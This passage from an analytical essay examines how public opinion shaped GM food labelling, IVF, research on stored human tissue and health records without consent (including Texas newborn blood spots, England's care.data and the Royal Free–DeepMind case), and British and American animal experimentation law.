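By March 2017 the difference was almost the same as three years earlier. Much of the estimated effect therefore depends on an unusually high figure just before the labels and an unusually low one just after. Labels may have calmed people for a few months, or the debate over the new law may have raised opposition temporarily. There were many respondents, but they answered on only five dates, which is too few to tell these explanations apart. Respondents in the two places also answered different questions, which makes it less certain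 that their answers would have moved together without the labels.

The study gives much stronger evidence against the industry's prediction, since neither survey taken after the labels appeared shows the rise in opposition that companies had feared. It doesn't show why opposition fell. Lusk suggested in a Purdue University article by Wallheimer that shoppers who saw the label on a brand they trusted might conclude that GM ingredients were acceptable. Vermont's labels only disclosed the use of genetic engineering, so a more alarming label could have had a different effect.

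### Why Europe and the United States differed

Majorities on both sides of the Atlantic disliked GM food or wanted it labeled. The six conditions from the previous section show how Europe differed.

| Condition | Europe, 1996–2004 | United States, 1996–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | High after several food scares | Low, with few people raising GM food unprompted |
| Avoidability | Easier once shops removed GM ingredients and labels spread | Difficult without labels, except by buying organic food |
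| Visible benefit | Little for shoppers after the tomato purée | Little for shoppers |
| Triggering event | BSE crisis and unlabelled soy | StarLink maize recall |
| Organised opponents | Environmental groups, consumer groups and some farmers | Similar groups, but facing large farming and food industries |
| Blocking institution | Governments that could hold up approvals, and supermarkets | Few federal obstacles, and eventually Vermont's legislature |

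Visible benefit cannot explain the difference between Europe and the United States, because shoppers saw little benefit in either place. A triggering event doesn't explain much either. In September 2000, campaigners found StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animals, in American taco shells. Companies recalled hundreds of products, but Congress passed no labelling law. The regulatory failure was much like those that had angered Europeans, but few Americans were paying attention to GM food, and the industry was already well established there.

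Many writers attribute the difference to trust in regulators. After BSE, Europeans had good reason to doubt official assurances about food, while the FDA had a better reputation. George Gaskell and colleagues compared the two publics in *Worlds Apart?* (1999) and found that Americans trusted regulators more. They also found that Europeans knew somewhat more about basic genetics, so ignorance is a poor explanation for European opposition. BSE probably made Europeans more worried about GM food, but it was not the only source of their opposition. In 1997, more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM food, four years before Austria recorded its first case of BSE.

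Retailers' power explains more about what happened to the food itself. A few chains sold much of Britain's food, often under their own names, which made them responsible for the ingredients. Dropping GM soy cost them little because they could buy ordinary soy, for example from Brazil, and customers did not miss it. Once one chain advertised its products as GM-free, its competitors risked losing customers if they did nothing. American shoppers bought more manufacturers' brands, and by the time many took an interest in GM food, nearly all American soy and maize was GM.

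Large buyers could have the same effect in the United States when a crop was easy to avoid. Monsanto sold American farmers an insect-resistant GM potato, but McDonald's and makers of crisps and frozen chips told their suppliers they did not want it. Monsanto withdrew the potato in 2001, although no new law required it to. Buyers could keep GM and non-GM potatoes separate much more easily than soybeans, because soybeans from many farms are stored together in one silo.

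Events in Europe after 2004 also suggest that retailers mattered more than the halt in approvals. The EU started approving GM crops again, but few labelled GM products returned to the shelves because shops still did not want to sell them. GM feed remained common, since meat from animals fed on it carried no label and shoppers had no easy way to object. The approval process mattered more on farms, where only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, has been grown widely in the EU, mostly in Spain.

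The US government decided in 1986 to regulate biotechnology under existing laws, while the EU passed a separate law for GM organisms in 1990. Both systems predated most of the public controversy, so public opinion did not create them both. But when opposition grew, European governments could simply withhold approval, whereas American opponents had to persuade a legislature to pass a new law.

### In vitro fertilisation

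GM soybeans mainly benefited farmers and seed companies. IVF, in which doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory and transfer the embryo to the uterus, helps people who might otherwise be unable to have a baby. Writers often cite IVF as a technology that the public opposed until people saw its benefit.

The evidence of early opposition to IVF is weak. Weber's *Pandora's Baby*, a review of Robin Marantz Henig's history of IVF, cites a 1969 poll in which more than half of American adults believed that IVF, artificial insemination and surrogacy were against God's will and would encourage promiscuity. As Weber describes it, the poll combined the three practices, so it does not show what people thought of IVF alone. It was also taken before any doctor had succeeded with IVF.

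Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England on 25 July 1978. Gallup began polling Americans ten days later and found that 60% favoured the procedure, 27% opposed it and 13% had no opinion. It also found that 53% would use IVF if they could not otherwise have a child. The original results appear in the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a set of papers for the US government. Kiefer's *Gallup Brain* gives the number of respondents as 2,684.

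The wording of the question probably raised support. Gallup told respondents that some people opposed the operation as "not natural" and others favoured it because it let a husband and wife have a child who otherwise could not. Support was highest among people who could already explain the procedure (75%), but they also tended to be better educated, so understanding it may not have been the reason for their support.

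*Happy Birthday Louise*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, disputes the usual story that the public opposed IVF at first and accepted it later. It argues that the public welcomed IVF from the start and that people have since rewritten the history. The Center is an advocacy group that opposes human cloning and "designer babies", so it has an interest in denying that such opposition fades, but the 1978 results support its basic point. Nobody asked the same question before and after the birth, so a large change in opinion is possible but unproven.

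Another poll that August is a better example of fading disapproval. Louis Harris and Associates interviewed 1,501 American women, and 85% thought married couples who could not otherwise have children should be able to use IVF. But 63% wanted to prohibit it until further tests had shown whether it caused birth defects, and only 24% wanted it available immediately. Most of the women thus accepted the purpose of IVF but thought doctors were moving too fast.

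Doctors did not wait for those tests. The first American IVF baby was born in December 1981, and The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* put the number born since 1985 at more than a million. As healthy children grew up, parents and doctors had direct evidence on the question that had worried the women in the Harris poll. In Australia, where researchers did repeat a question, support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*. Approval there was already high, so visible benefits seem to have strengthened support more than they reversed opposition.

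Opponents in the United States affected federal funding. Time's *The First Test-Tube Baby* reports that a 1975 order barred the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) from funding IVF experiments without an ethics board's approval. The board did not exist until 1978. It heard 179 witnesses and received more than 2,000 letters and postcards. In its summary for HEW, the board noted that some witnesses were certain most Americans opposed the research on ethical or religious grounds. The polls showed majority support for IVF itself, though women in the Harris poll opposed federal funding by 50% to 42%.

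The government let the board lapse in 1980, so nobody could approve a grant. Private clinics went ahead without federal money, so the research rules attached to that money didn't apply to them. Britain instead set up a national regulator under a 1990 law. It licenses clinics and limits research on embryos to their first 14 days. The public accepted IVF under both systems.

In May 2024, 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable and 10% considered it wrong, according to Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*. But 49% accepted destroying the frozen embryos it produces, while 43% did not. In February 2024, Alabama's Supreme Court had ruled that embryos count as children under state law, and clinics stopped treatment for fear of liability. Within weeks, the state passed a law to protect the clinics, but it left the legal status of embryos unresolved.

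## Research on human tissue and health records without consent

People whose leftover blood, tissue or medical records go to researchers often don't know about it, unlike couples who use IVF, who ask for the treatment. A hospital or health agency collected the material to test or treat patients and later found another use for it. AI developers do much the same when they train on users' chats by default. The second use can be valuable and rarely harms anyone directly, but most people would like to be asked first.

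In 1951 a Baltimore hospital took cancer cells from a patient, Henrietta Lacks, and gave them to a researcher without telling her. The cells multiplied indefinitely in the laboratory and became a standard tool of biology. *Our Theater of Anonymity* follows the dispute over them to 2023, when her family settled a lawsuit against a company that had profited from the cells. Most research on human tissue without consent attracts no attention. The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human participants, does not require consent for work on *de-identified* samples, which carry no names or other identifying details, because it does not count such work as research on a "human subject".

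### How many people would agree

American parents were much more willing to let researchers use their child's newborn blood sample if someone asked permission first. In an internet survey of a nationally representative sample, published in 2009, 76% were willing with permission and 28% without it. If all the others objected to use without permission, the opinion margin against it was 44 points. Each parent considered both situations, which probably sharpened the contrast, and only half of those invited took part. Still, nearly half of the parents seem to have objected to not being asked rather than to the research itself. Beth Tarini, who led the survey, warned in *Parents OK baby sample research with permission* that parents who dislike a legal practice "could easily change the law".

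More detailed surveys suggest that people want to know how their samples and data are used about as much as they want to control that use. *A Survey of U.S Adults' Opinions* (Kaufman, Baker and colleagues, 2016) asked a probability sample of 2,601 adults about a planned national study of genes and health. Of these, 79% thought the study should go ahead and 54% said they would probably or definitely join. The survey then showed each respondent one of several consent arrangements, chosen at random. Of those shown *broad consent*, in which a donor agrees once to all future research, 64% said they would share their samples and data, compared with 72% to 75% of those shown arrangements that gave donors more say over individual studies or types of research. The difference disappeared when the description also promised a website showing which studies were using a donor's information.

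Kaufman and colleagues' respondents cared who received the material. While 79% would share it with NIH, only 52% would do so with drug companies and 39% with universities abroad. ChatGPT users in Tran and colleagues' experiment hardly distinguished between recipients, perhaps because, unlike Kaufman and colleagues' respondents, they were not asked about each one directly.

No consent rule would please everyone. In *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent*, De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues (2016) asked 1,599 adults to judge five policies for a biobank, which stores samples for research. Broad consent, given once for future research, was unacceptable to 44%, and asking donors for consent before every study was unacceptable to 43%. Between 28% and 35% rejected compromises such as broad consent with an easy way to withdraw.

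At first, about two-thirds of the respondents were willing to donate under broad consent. That fell to roughly 55% if companies might profit from the research, and to half if the research might make abortion safer and more effective. Removing names does not address these objections, because they are about what the research is for.

Many people who reject broad consent when they can compare it with alternatives will accept it when it is the only option. In *Public Attitudes toward Consent and Data Sharing in Biobank Research*, Sanderson, Brothers and colleagues (2017) showed each patient surveyed from 11 American health systems one of three arrangements. About 66% said they would join a biobank, whichever arrangement they saw. Only 16% of eligible patients completed the survey, so it probably overstates enthusiasm for research, but the low response rate doesn't easily explain why the three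 groups were about equally willing to join.

### Newborn blood in Texas

American states test newborns for rare diseases by pricking the baby's heel and collecting a few drops of blood on a paper card. Early treatment can prevent disability or death, so states usually test every baby whose parents do not object. Some blood remains on the card after testing. Texas used to throw the cards away after a short time, but in 2002 its health department began keeping them for research without telling parents.

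Internal emails in The Texas Tribune's *DNA Deception* (2010) show that officials knew parents had not agreed to this. In 2006, Texas A&M University wanted to announce that it would soon be storing the cards. One official replied that a press release "would most likely only generate negative publicity", and the university dropped the idea.

Parents sued in 2009, and the legislature responded that year with a law requiring the department to tell parents about the storage and let them refuse it. Akst's *Consent issues nix blood samples* reports that by November the department had received about 6,900 refusal forms from nearly 250,000 births, or less than 3%.

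The Texas Tribune's *DSHS Will Destroy Blood Spots* (2009) reported that the department settled the lawsuit in December 2009 by agreeing to destroy all blood samples taken before 27 May 2009. Privacy campaigners then proposed asking the families for electronic consent instead, and the plaintiffs were willing to cancel the settlement to allow it. But in February 2010 the Tribune revealed that the department had given 800 de-identified samples to a military laboratory, which was building a DNA database to help identify missing people and solve old crimes. Officials had not told the plaintiffs or the public. The plaintiffs withdrew their offer, and the department sent more than 5 million blood-spot cards to an incinerator, according to the Tribune's *DNA Destruction* (2010).

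The military laboratory had received about one card in 6,000. State senator Bob Deuell, who had supported the rescue plan, said the plan failed because of the disclosure. The department might not have accepted it anyway, since it said it did not intend to back out of the settlement. Even so, the department's secrecy had lost it the trust of people who were trying to save its archive.

Texas changed to opt-in for longer storage of newborn blood samples in 2011. The arguments appear in the House Research Organization's *Revising confidentiality requirements for newborn blood screening* (2011), an analysis for state legislators. Supporters said that many parents had no idea the state kept their child's blood. Some opponents feared that a decision form would alarm parents into refusing and that a short-staffed agency would struggle to track the answers. Privacy campaigners opposed the bill as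 too weak, partly because it did not restrict what recipients could do with the data. Parents have received a decision form since June 2012, and the state now destroys the blood sample cards after two years unless parents agree to longer storage.

### Minnesota and the limits of a court victory

Minnesota also kept leftover blood indefinitely, although parents could ask the state to destroy it. By the end of 2008, the state had more than 800,000 samples, and researchers had used over 50,000 for purposes beyond the original screening. These figures come from *Bearder v. State of Minnesota* (2011), the state Supreme Court's ruling on a lawsuit by nine families. The families relied on a 2006 state law that required written consent for the use of genetic information.

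The Minnesota Department of Health argued that a blood sample was not genetic information until someone analysed it. The court disagreed, because nobody could store the blood without also storing the DNA inside it. The department could screen babies without written consent, but it needed consent for other uses that no statute expressly allowed. In January 2014 it began destroying about 1.1 million archived samples and test results, as it announced in *Lawsuit settlement allows newborn screening program to move forward* (2014). Research stopped at laboratories around the state, according to the Minnesota Daily's *State juggles privacy and research*.

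Four months later the legislature reversed part of the families' victory. A new law, backed by a dozen medical organisations, let the department keep samples and results indefinitely unless a parent objected (MPR News, *Dayton signs bill for newborn screening program*, 2014). The state may use them without written consent to improve screening and develop new tests. Research unrelated to screening still requires written consent, and nobody may sell the samples (Olson, *Newborn Screening*, 2014). Those rules were still in force in August 2025, when Klarqvist described them for state legislators in *The Minnesota Newborn Screening Program* (2025).

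Parents have had less success in Michigan, which has no law like Minnesota's. The state has required consent for research use since 2010 but stores samples even from families who do not consent. During a lawsuit, it agreed in 2022 to destroy 3.4 million samples, according to *Current Status of Newborn Bloodspot Screening Worldwide 2024*. In June 2025 a federal appeals court ruled unanimously that the programme did not violate the Constitution. The judges wrote that they could not "elevate every concern to a 'fundamental right'" (CBS News' *Appeals court rules Michigan's newborn blood screening program constitutional*).

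A lawsuit by parents led New Jersey to cut its storage period for most samples from 23 years to two (*Lovaglio v. Baston*). A court later dismissed the case, in October 2026, and the parents' lawyers at the Institute for Justice announced an appeal. The state can still store samples for the shorter period without consent.

### The attempt to require consent everywhere

In September 2015 the US Department of Health and Human Services and 15 other federal agencies proposed a rule that would have required researchers to get consent to use any human specimen, even a de-identified one. A patient could give broad consent once for unspecified future studies. The proposal did not cover de-identified medical records, according to *Lessons from HeLa Cells*.

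The agencies cited surveys in support, including a telephone survey of 751 people in Iowa, of whom 67% preferred opt-in, 18% preferred opt-out and 5% thought no consent was necessary. The respondents were mostly white, female and well educated, so the exact figures are weak evidence of national opinion. Publicity about Lacks and later scandals probably also influenced the proposal. In one scandal, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona had given blood for diabetes research, and scientists also used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. Arizona State University settled with the tribe members in 2010.

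Universities and hospitals objected that clinics would have to obtain and track consent for material they would otherwise throw away. Small hospitals might stop supplying samples, leaving researchers more dependent on patients at large academic centres. The rule could also weaken privacy, since hospitals would have to keep samples linked to names to honour refusals. Some critics doubted that patients would learn much from another form about unspecified research. In 2016 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended withdrawing the whole proposal.

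Most public comments on the specimen requirement opposed it, and the agencies left it out of the final rule in January 2017. They kept a smaller change, so consent forms for studies that collect identifiable samples or data must now state whether researchers may later use de-identified versions for other work. The opponents had serious arguments, but the comments were a poor measure of public opinion because universities employ people to answer such proposals and patients who have never heard of the practice have no reason to write.

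Some funders are stricter than the regulation. NIH expects consent for both future research use and broad data sharing in the genomic research it covers, even when the specimens are de-identified, according to *Electronic Video Consent to Power Precision Health Research*.

### Family doctors' records in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) holds medical records for nearly the whole population. A 2012 law required family doctors (GPs) to upload their records to a central database for planning and research. The programme, called *care.data*, let patients opt out. In January 2014 NHS England spent £1 million on a leaflet for 22 million homes. The leaflet did not name care.data or include an opt-out form. It told people who were unhappy to speak to their GP practice (*The care.data consensus*).

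In a survey of 1,400 members of the public, 23% remembered receiving the leaflet about care.data and 45% did not understand the scheme, according to *Media content analysis of general practitioners’ reactions to care.data*. In another survey, 80% of 600 GPs felt they did not know enough about the scheme, although patients were supposed to ask them about it. *You hoped we would sleep walk into accepting the collection* describes a later poll in which 31% of GPs said that, unless the scheme became opt-in, they would opt their patients out themselves, which would have been unlawful.

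NHS England postponed care.data for six months in February 2014, within weeks of launching it. Days later the *Daily Telegraph* reported that a professional body for insurance actuaries had obtained hospital records covering 47 million patients. The government then passed a law restricting the release of such data to purposes connected with health or social care. *Controlling new knowledge* notes that officials also replaced the programme's stated aim to "drive economic growth" through research with one about understanding diseases and developing treatments. The government closed the programme in July 2016 after an official review of data security and consent.

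In May 2021 the NHS announced another attempt to collect GP records, starting on 1 July. Newspapers and doctors' organisations complained about the short notice, and more than a million people opted out in June. The government delayed the collection to September, then postponed it indefinitely. By 2024 over 5% of people had opted out of the use of their NHS data for research and planning. *Challenges in understanding inequities in help-seeking for possible cancer symptoms* links this rate to care.data, the 2021 plan and another NHS data project.

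### The Royal Free hospital and DeepMind

In September 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed to send partial records of about 1.6 million patients to Google's AI company DeepMind. The records identified the patients and covered the previous five years, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. DeepMind was building an app to alert doctors to acute kidney injury. The app used an existing NHS formula and no AI, and the agreement did not allow DeepMind to train AI on the records.

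In April 2016, *New Scientist* revealed how much data DeepMind had received. The hospital said it could rely on patients' implied consent because the app supported their care. But it had sent the records for testing, before doctors were using the app, and most of the 1.6 million people would never have kidney trouble. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the hospital had broken the law, partly because it had not adequately informed patients (ICO's *Royal Free* (2017)).

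The consequences were mild. The ICO asked the hospital to sign a commitment to change its practices but imposed no fine, and doctors kept using the app. An independent review found that DeepMind had not broken the law, because it was only processing data on the hospital's behalf (IAPP's *UK ICO rules NHS AI deal violates data protection law*). The legal duty to inform patients fell on the hospital, not DeepMind. Patients later tried to bring a group claim against Google and DeepMind, but the Court of Appeal rejected it in December 2024.

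### What asking costs

Researchers lose more samples because people do not reply than because they refuse. *Eliciting parental support for the use of newborn blood spots* reports that over 80% of parents who answered a request agreed, but the initial response rate was 22% and attrition was 27%. If 22% of families reply and 80% of those agree, researchers can use about 18% of the samples. Under the Texas opt-out of 2009, they could have used more than 97%. Response rates depend on when and how researchers ask, so other programmes may do much better than 18%, but the difference explains why researchers argue for opt-out.

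People who agree to take part also differ from those who do not. In Kaufman and colleagues' survey, 60% of adults in their twenties said they would join the study, compared with 47% of those aged 60 or over, who are more likely to have the diseases under study. Sanderson and colleagues found that white, better-educated and less religious patients were more willing to take part. A treatment based on volunteers' data may therefore suit some groups better than others. Opt-outs can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. In England, opt-out rates vary by age, sex and region, but researchers do not yet know how much this distorts their results.

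Some ethicists conclude that patients have a duty to help with medical research. *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* applies the principle of "easy rescue", which holds that people should help others when they can do a lot of good with little sacrifice. The argument is strong for de-identified records that scientists use to study a common disease. It is weaker when the research conflicts with a donor's moral beliefs, because the donor may not consider the sacrifice small. It also does not justify concealing the use of tissue or records.

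Secrecy can lose researchers more samples than an opt-out would. Texas destroyed more than 5 million newborn blood spot cards that it had kept without offering parents a choice. If it had offered one from 2002 and parents had refused at the 2009 rate, it would have lost roughly 140,000 cards. Baylor College of Medicine's *Better policies on use of newborn blood spots can enhance research* reports scientists' warning that destroying blood spots also removes information that could lead to better diagnosis and treatment of genetic diseases.

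### Why most of this research continues

Scientists still use de-identified samples without consent on a large scale, and few people try to stop them. *Genes, cells, and biobanks* notes that legal disputes over research consent are rare, but a single dispute can end a biobank. Three of the six conditions for judging a case were important in these disputes: a triggering event, an institution that could block the practice, and an easy way to refuse.

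| Practice | How people found out | Who could stop it | Could people refuse? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas blood spots | Lawsuit and press | Court | Not effectively before 2009 | Archive destroyed, then opt-in |
| Minnesota blood spots | Lawsuit | Court enforcing a genetic privacy law | Yes, on request | Archive destroyed, then opt-out for storage |
| care.data | Leaflet, GPs and press | Government | Yes, through a GP | Closed |
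| 2021 GP records plan | Press and GPs | Government | Yes, by a form or online | Postponed indefinitely |
| Royal Free and DeepMind | Press | Regulator | Few knew there was anything to refuse | Hospital promised changes |
| De-identified tissue in the US | Usually they do not | Nobody, where the rules allow it | Usually not | Continues |

Press coverage was not enough by itself to stop a project. The Royal Free app stayed in use even though the dispute made national news and the regulator found a breach. Courts made more difference where judges could enforce a specific law, as in Minnesota, than in Michigan, where parents had to rely on the Constitution and lost.

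English patients could opt out without going to court or proving harm, and each refusal made the planned database less complete. An opt-out does little damage when few people use it, as in Texas in 2009, but it lets objectors act immediately once a practice is in the news. Someone who learns that a laboratory once used their de-identified tissue has no comparable option, since the laboratory may be unable to tell which sample was theirs.

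Acceptance of research without consent depends partly on people not knowing about it. *A survey of patient perspectives on the research use of health information*, a Canadian study, found that most patients were comfortable with researchers using de-identified samples without consent, but over a third were unsure or uncomfortable. It warned of a possible backlash if such patients found out that this was already happening.

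## Experiments on animals

Experiments on animals are much better known than research on stored human tissue, and they have continued for a century and a half despite riots, undercover films and petitions with over a million signatures. Lawmakers have banned some uses, such as cosmetics testing in Europe, but licensed most others.

### Approval and its conditions

Since 2001 Gallup has asked Americans every year whether medical testing on animals is morally acceptable or morally wrong. The share calling it acceptable fell from 65% in 2001 to 47% in 2025, according to Rise for Animals, a campaign group that cites Gallup's figures. It then fell to 45%, the lowest in the series, according to the Washington Times (2026). *Medical Testing on Animals ‘Morally Wrong’ Say 44% of Americans* (2017), from the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which also opposes the tests, reports that the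 share calling them morally wrong rose from 26% in 2001 to 44% in 2017. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* describes Americans in 2026 as almost evenly split, with Republicans eight points more accepting than Democrats.

Pew Research Center asks whether people favour or oppose the use of animals in scientific research, a broader category than medical testing. Its *Opinion About the Use of Animals in Research* reports that 52% were in favour and 43% were opposed in 2009. *Americans are divided over the use of animals in scientific research*, also from Pew, reports that 47% were in favour and 52% were opposed in 2018. The opinion margin, measured as opposition minus support, therefore moved from minus 9 to plus 5 points. In 2014, 60% of men were in favour, compared with 35% of women.

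British pollsters have asked in more detail what people will accept. MORI interviewed 2,009 adults for *Attitudes Towards Experimentation on Live Animals* (1999), a survey for *New Scientist*. Asked without any introduction, 64% disagreed with animal experiments. When the question began with the scientists' view that experiments speed up medical progress, opposition fell by 22 points and a slim majority was in favour. Approval also depended on the purpose of the experiment. The table combines the survey's main findings with the detailed results in Ipsos' *Attitudes Towards Experimentation on Live Animals*.

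| Purpose of the experiment | Approve if mice may suffer (%) |
|---|---|
| Developing a drug for childhood leukaemia | 65 |
| Developing an AIDS vaccine | 56 |
| Testing a new painkiller | 47 |
| Studying how hearing works | 36 |
| Testing a garden insecticide | 29 |
| Testing a cosmetics ingredient | 12 |

Approval was lower for monkeys, at 52% for the leukaemia drug and 35% for the painkiller.

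Later surveys for the British government found the same pattern. *Public attitudes to animal research in 2016* (Clemence and Leaman, 2016) reports that 65% could accept animal research for medical purposes where there was no alternative. Only 39% accepted it for all types of research on the same condition, and 26% wanted the government to ban it altogether.

People can also accept a practice they think is wrong. Kiefer's *Americans, Britons at Odds on Animal Testing* reports that in spring 2003 a majority of Britons told Gallup that medical testing on animals was morally wrong, while 63% of Americans called it acceptable. Yet in British surveys between 2002 and 2010, about three-quarters of respondents said they could accept animal experiments for medical research. Some of the difference comes from the wording, since people can say "I can accept" without giving moral approval.

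Ipsos MORI's *Views on the use of animals in scientific research* (2012) shows how mixed people's feelings are. It counts 85% of Britons as "conditional acceptors", who agreed with at least one statement accepting experiments under some condition, and 37% as "objectors", who opposed all experiments on welfare grounds or wanted a ban. These add up to 122%, so at least 22% belonged to both groups. *Critiquing imaginaries of ‘the public’ in UK dialogue around animal research* argues that such polls push ambivalent people into being for or against. The overlap supports that criticism, and it lets researchers and campaigners count some of the same people as supporters.

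In February 2021 a YouGov poll found that 68% of respondents would support ending animal experiments in British medical research and replacing them with other methods. *Modernizing Medical Research to Benefit People and Animals* cites the poll and notes that a group opposed to animal experiments commissioned it. A person could consistently give that answer and also accept medical experiments, as 65% had five years earlier, because the government's question assumed that no alternative existed and YouGov's assumed that one did. Many people apparently want scientists to stop using animals as soon as they can do without them, so much of the public dispute is about when that will be.

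The fact that people take medicines is poor evidence that they approve of animal testing. In the 1999 survey, 35% said they or a close relative had recently taken a prescribed drug for a serious illness, but only about one in six of those people realised the drug would have been tested on animals.

### Opinion and the number of experiments

British law requires scientists to report every *procedure*, meaning anything done to a living animal for science that may cause at least as much pain or distress as the skilled insertion of a needle. Breeding a genetically altered mouse also counts. The procedure totals in the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2024* (2025) and *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) can be compared with public opinion.

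| Period | Britons who accept experiments for medical research | Procedures in Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2010 | Steady at about 76% from 2002 | Rose from 2.62 million in 2001 |
| 2010–2015 | Fell to 66% in 2012 and 64% in 2014 | Reached a peak of 4.14 million in 2015 |
| 2015–2018 | About two-thirds, on a new wording | Began to fall |
| 2018–2025 | No official survey | Fell to 2.54 million in 2025 |

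The number of procedures did not follow public opinion. It peaked after approval had dropped, and most of the later fall came while approval was stable or unmeasured. The Home Office attributes much of the growth before 2013 to new technology for breeding genetically altered animals, and says research priorities, the economy and the pandemic also influenced the totals. The official survey stopped during the pandemic, and the government had still not restarted it in February 2025, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Clark, 2025, *Medicine*).

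Scientists also experiment on the animals that people most want to protect. In 2016, 48% of Britons accepted the use of rats in medical research for people's benefit, but only 18% accepted the use of dogs and 17% the use of large monkeys. Vet Times (2026) reports that procedures on primates rose by 15% in 2025, to 2,236, and those on dogs by 9%, to 2,889. The numbers for 2024 had been unusually low, so this may not be a trend. Regulatory purposes, mainly safety tests, accounted for 88% of the procedures on primates and 73% of those on dogs. Drug regulators generally expect data from a second species as well as rodents, so a company could not simply stop using dogs to respect public opinion.

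### Britain's laws of 1876 and 1986

In 1874 a French scientist, Eugène Magnan, injected dogs with alcohol and absinthe at a medical meeting in Norwich. Some of the doctors present protested, and an animal welfare society brought a prosecution, but Magnan had returned to France. The writer Frances Power Cobbe was already campaigning for restrictions. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, then recommended regulation, and Parliament passed the Cruelty to Animals Act on 15 August 1876. Hamilton's *On the Cruelty to Animals Act, 15 August 1876* calls it the first law in the world on the use of live animals in science.

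The UK Parliament's *Cruelty to Animals Act* prohibited any painful experiment on a living animal "except subject to the restrictions imposed by this Act". Experimenters needed a licence from the Home Secretary and normally had to use an anaesthetic and kill the animal before it woke. A certificate signed by senior figures in medicine and science could exempt them from either the anaesthetic rule or the killing rule. Doctors had lobbied hard while the bill was before Parliament, and opponents of experiments called the result the "Vivisector's Charter". *Why the anti-vivisection movement took an absolutist view*, published by Understanding Animal Research, a group that speaks for the research sector, quotes Cobbe's complaint that her bill "was twisted into a bill protecting their tormentors". She had been willing to compromise but afterwards demanded total prohibition.

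Later events largely support her description. From 1882 the Home Office took advice on licence applications from an association that doctors had founded to promote experimental medicine. Experiments increased from a few hundred a year in the late 1870s to more than 5 million a year in the early 1970s. The law did not limit how many animals scientists could use, but it probably spared many animals pain by making anaesthesia normal practice at a time when some physiologists neglected it.

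Public anger alone did not change the law for 110 years. In 1903 two Swedish activists described the dissection of a brown dog before students at University College London, and said the dog had been conscious. The scientist, William Bayliss, won a libel case, and medical students later rioted over a statue of the dog in Battersea. A second royal commission followed, but Parliament left the act in place. In 1975 a newspaper published photographs of beagles that a chemical company had forced to inhale smoke from a tobacco substitute. The photographs also caused an outcry, but Parliament did not pass a new act until 1986.

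The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 came mostly from negotiation. Vets and moderate reformers put joint proposals to the government in 1983, while several anti-vivisection societies opposed the bill because it would keep experiments legal. Understanding Animal Research's *UK animal research regulation* explains that the act requires separate licences for the place, the project and the person. Before licensing a project, officials must weigh its likely benefit against the harm to the animals. They must also be satisfied that no animal-free method would work and that the researchers will use as few animals as possible.

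This is still a licensing system, but it lets ministers stop particular uses without another act of Parliament. In 1997 and 1998 the government ended cosmetics testing and the use of great apes by refusing licences. Understanding Animal Research's *World Day for Animals in Laboratories* also lists bans on testing tobacco and household products.

The same discretion lets ministers bring a practice back without telling the public. In 2019 the government resumed licensing some animal tests on cosmetics ingredients, because chemicals law required data on the safety of workers who handle them. The public learned of this through a court case brought by campaigners. They lost in May 2023, when the judge found the change lawful, but the government stopped issuing new licences for such tests within weeks. In a YouGov poll for a campaign group, 85% had opposed bringing cosmetics tests back, according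 to Professional Beauty's *85% of Brits against the reintroduction of animal testing for cosmetics*.

### American exposures and what Congress did

No federal animal welfare law covered American laboratories until 1966. In the summer of 1965 a Dalmatian called Pepper disappeared from a farm in Pennsylvania, and her owners traced her to a New York hospital, where she had died in an experiment. Joseph Resnick, a congressman who had tried to help them, introduced a bill against the theft of pets for research. On 4 February 1966 *Life* magazine published photographs of starving dogs at a Maryland dealer's premises under the headline "Concentration Camps for Dogs". President Johnson signed the law, now called the Animal Welfare Act, that August. The case is an unusually clear example of a triggering event that helped a bill already before Congress.

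The law addressed the problem shown in the photographs. It required dealers in dogs and cats to have a licence, and laboratories to meet standards for housing dogs, cats, primates, rabbits, hamsters and guinea pigs. Families became less likely to lose a dog to a laboratory. But Congress did not regulate the treatment of animals during experiments, so a dog bred for research had little protection once an experiment began.

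In the 1980s, activists exposed conditions inside laboratories. In 1981 Alex Pacheco, a founder of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), volunteered at a laboratory in Silver Spring, Maryland, where the psychologist Edward Taub had cut sensory nerves in monkeys' limbs. Pacheco photographed filthy cages and untreated wounds, and police removed 17 monkeys. A judge convicted Taub of failing to provide adequate veterinary care for six of them. Taub appealed, and none of the convictions survived. Maryland's highest court threw out the last one, holding that the state's cruelty law did not apply to federally funded research. Taub later used his findings from the monkeys to develop a successful therapy for people recovering from strokes. Defenders of animal research cite this therapy, while opponents cite the conditions in which the monkeys were kept.

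In May 1984 the Animal Liberation Front, a network of activists who break into laboratories, stole about 60 hours of videotape from a head injury laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers had filmed themselves injuring baboons' brains with a hydraulic device and joking about the animals. PETA edited the tapes into a short film. In July 1985 protesters occupied offices at NIH, which funded the work, and the government suspended the money four days later.

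Congress strengthened the Animal Welfare Act in December 1985. Each laboratory must now have a committee, with at least one member from outside the institution, to review experiments on the species the act covers. Researchers must minimise pain and consider alternatives, and institutions must give dogs exercise and look after primates' psychological well-being. But Congress barred the Agriculture Department from regulating the design or performance of the research. A committee can ask for more pain relief or reject a project, but painful experiments it approves are legal.

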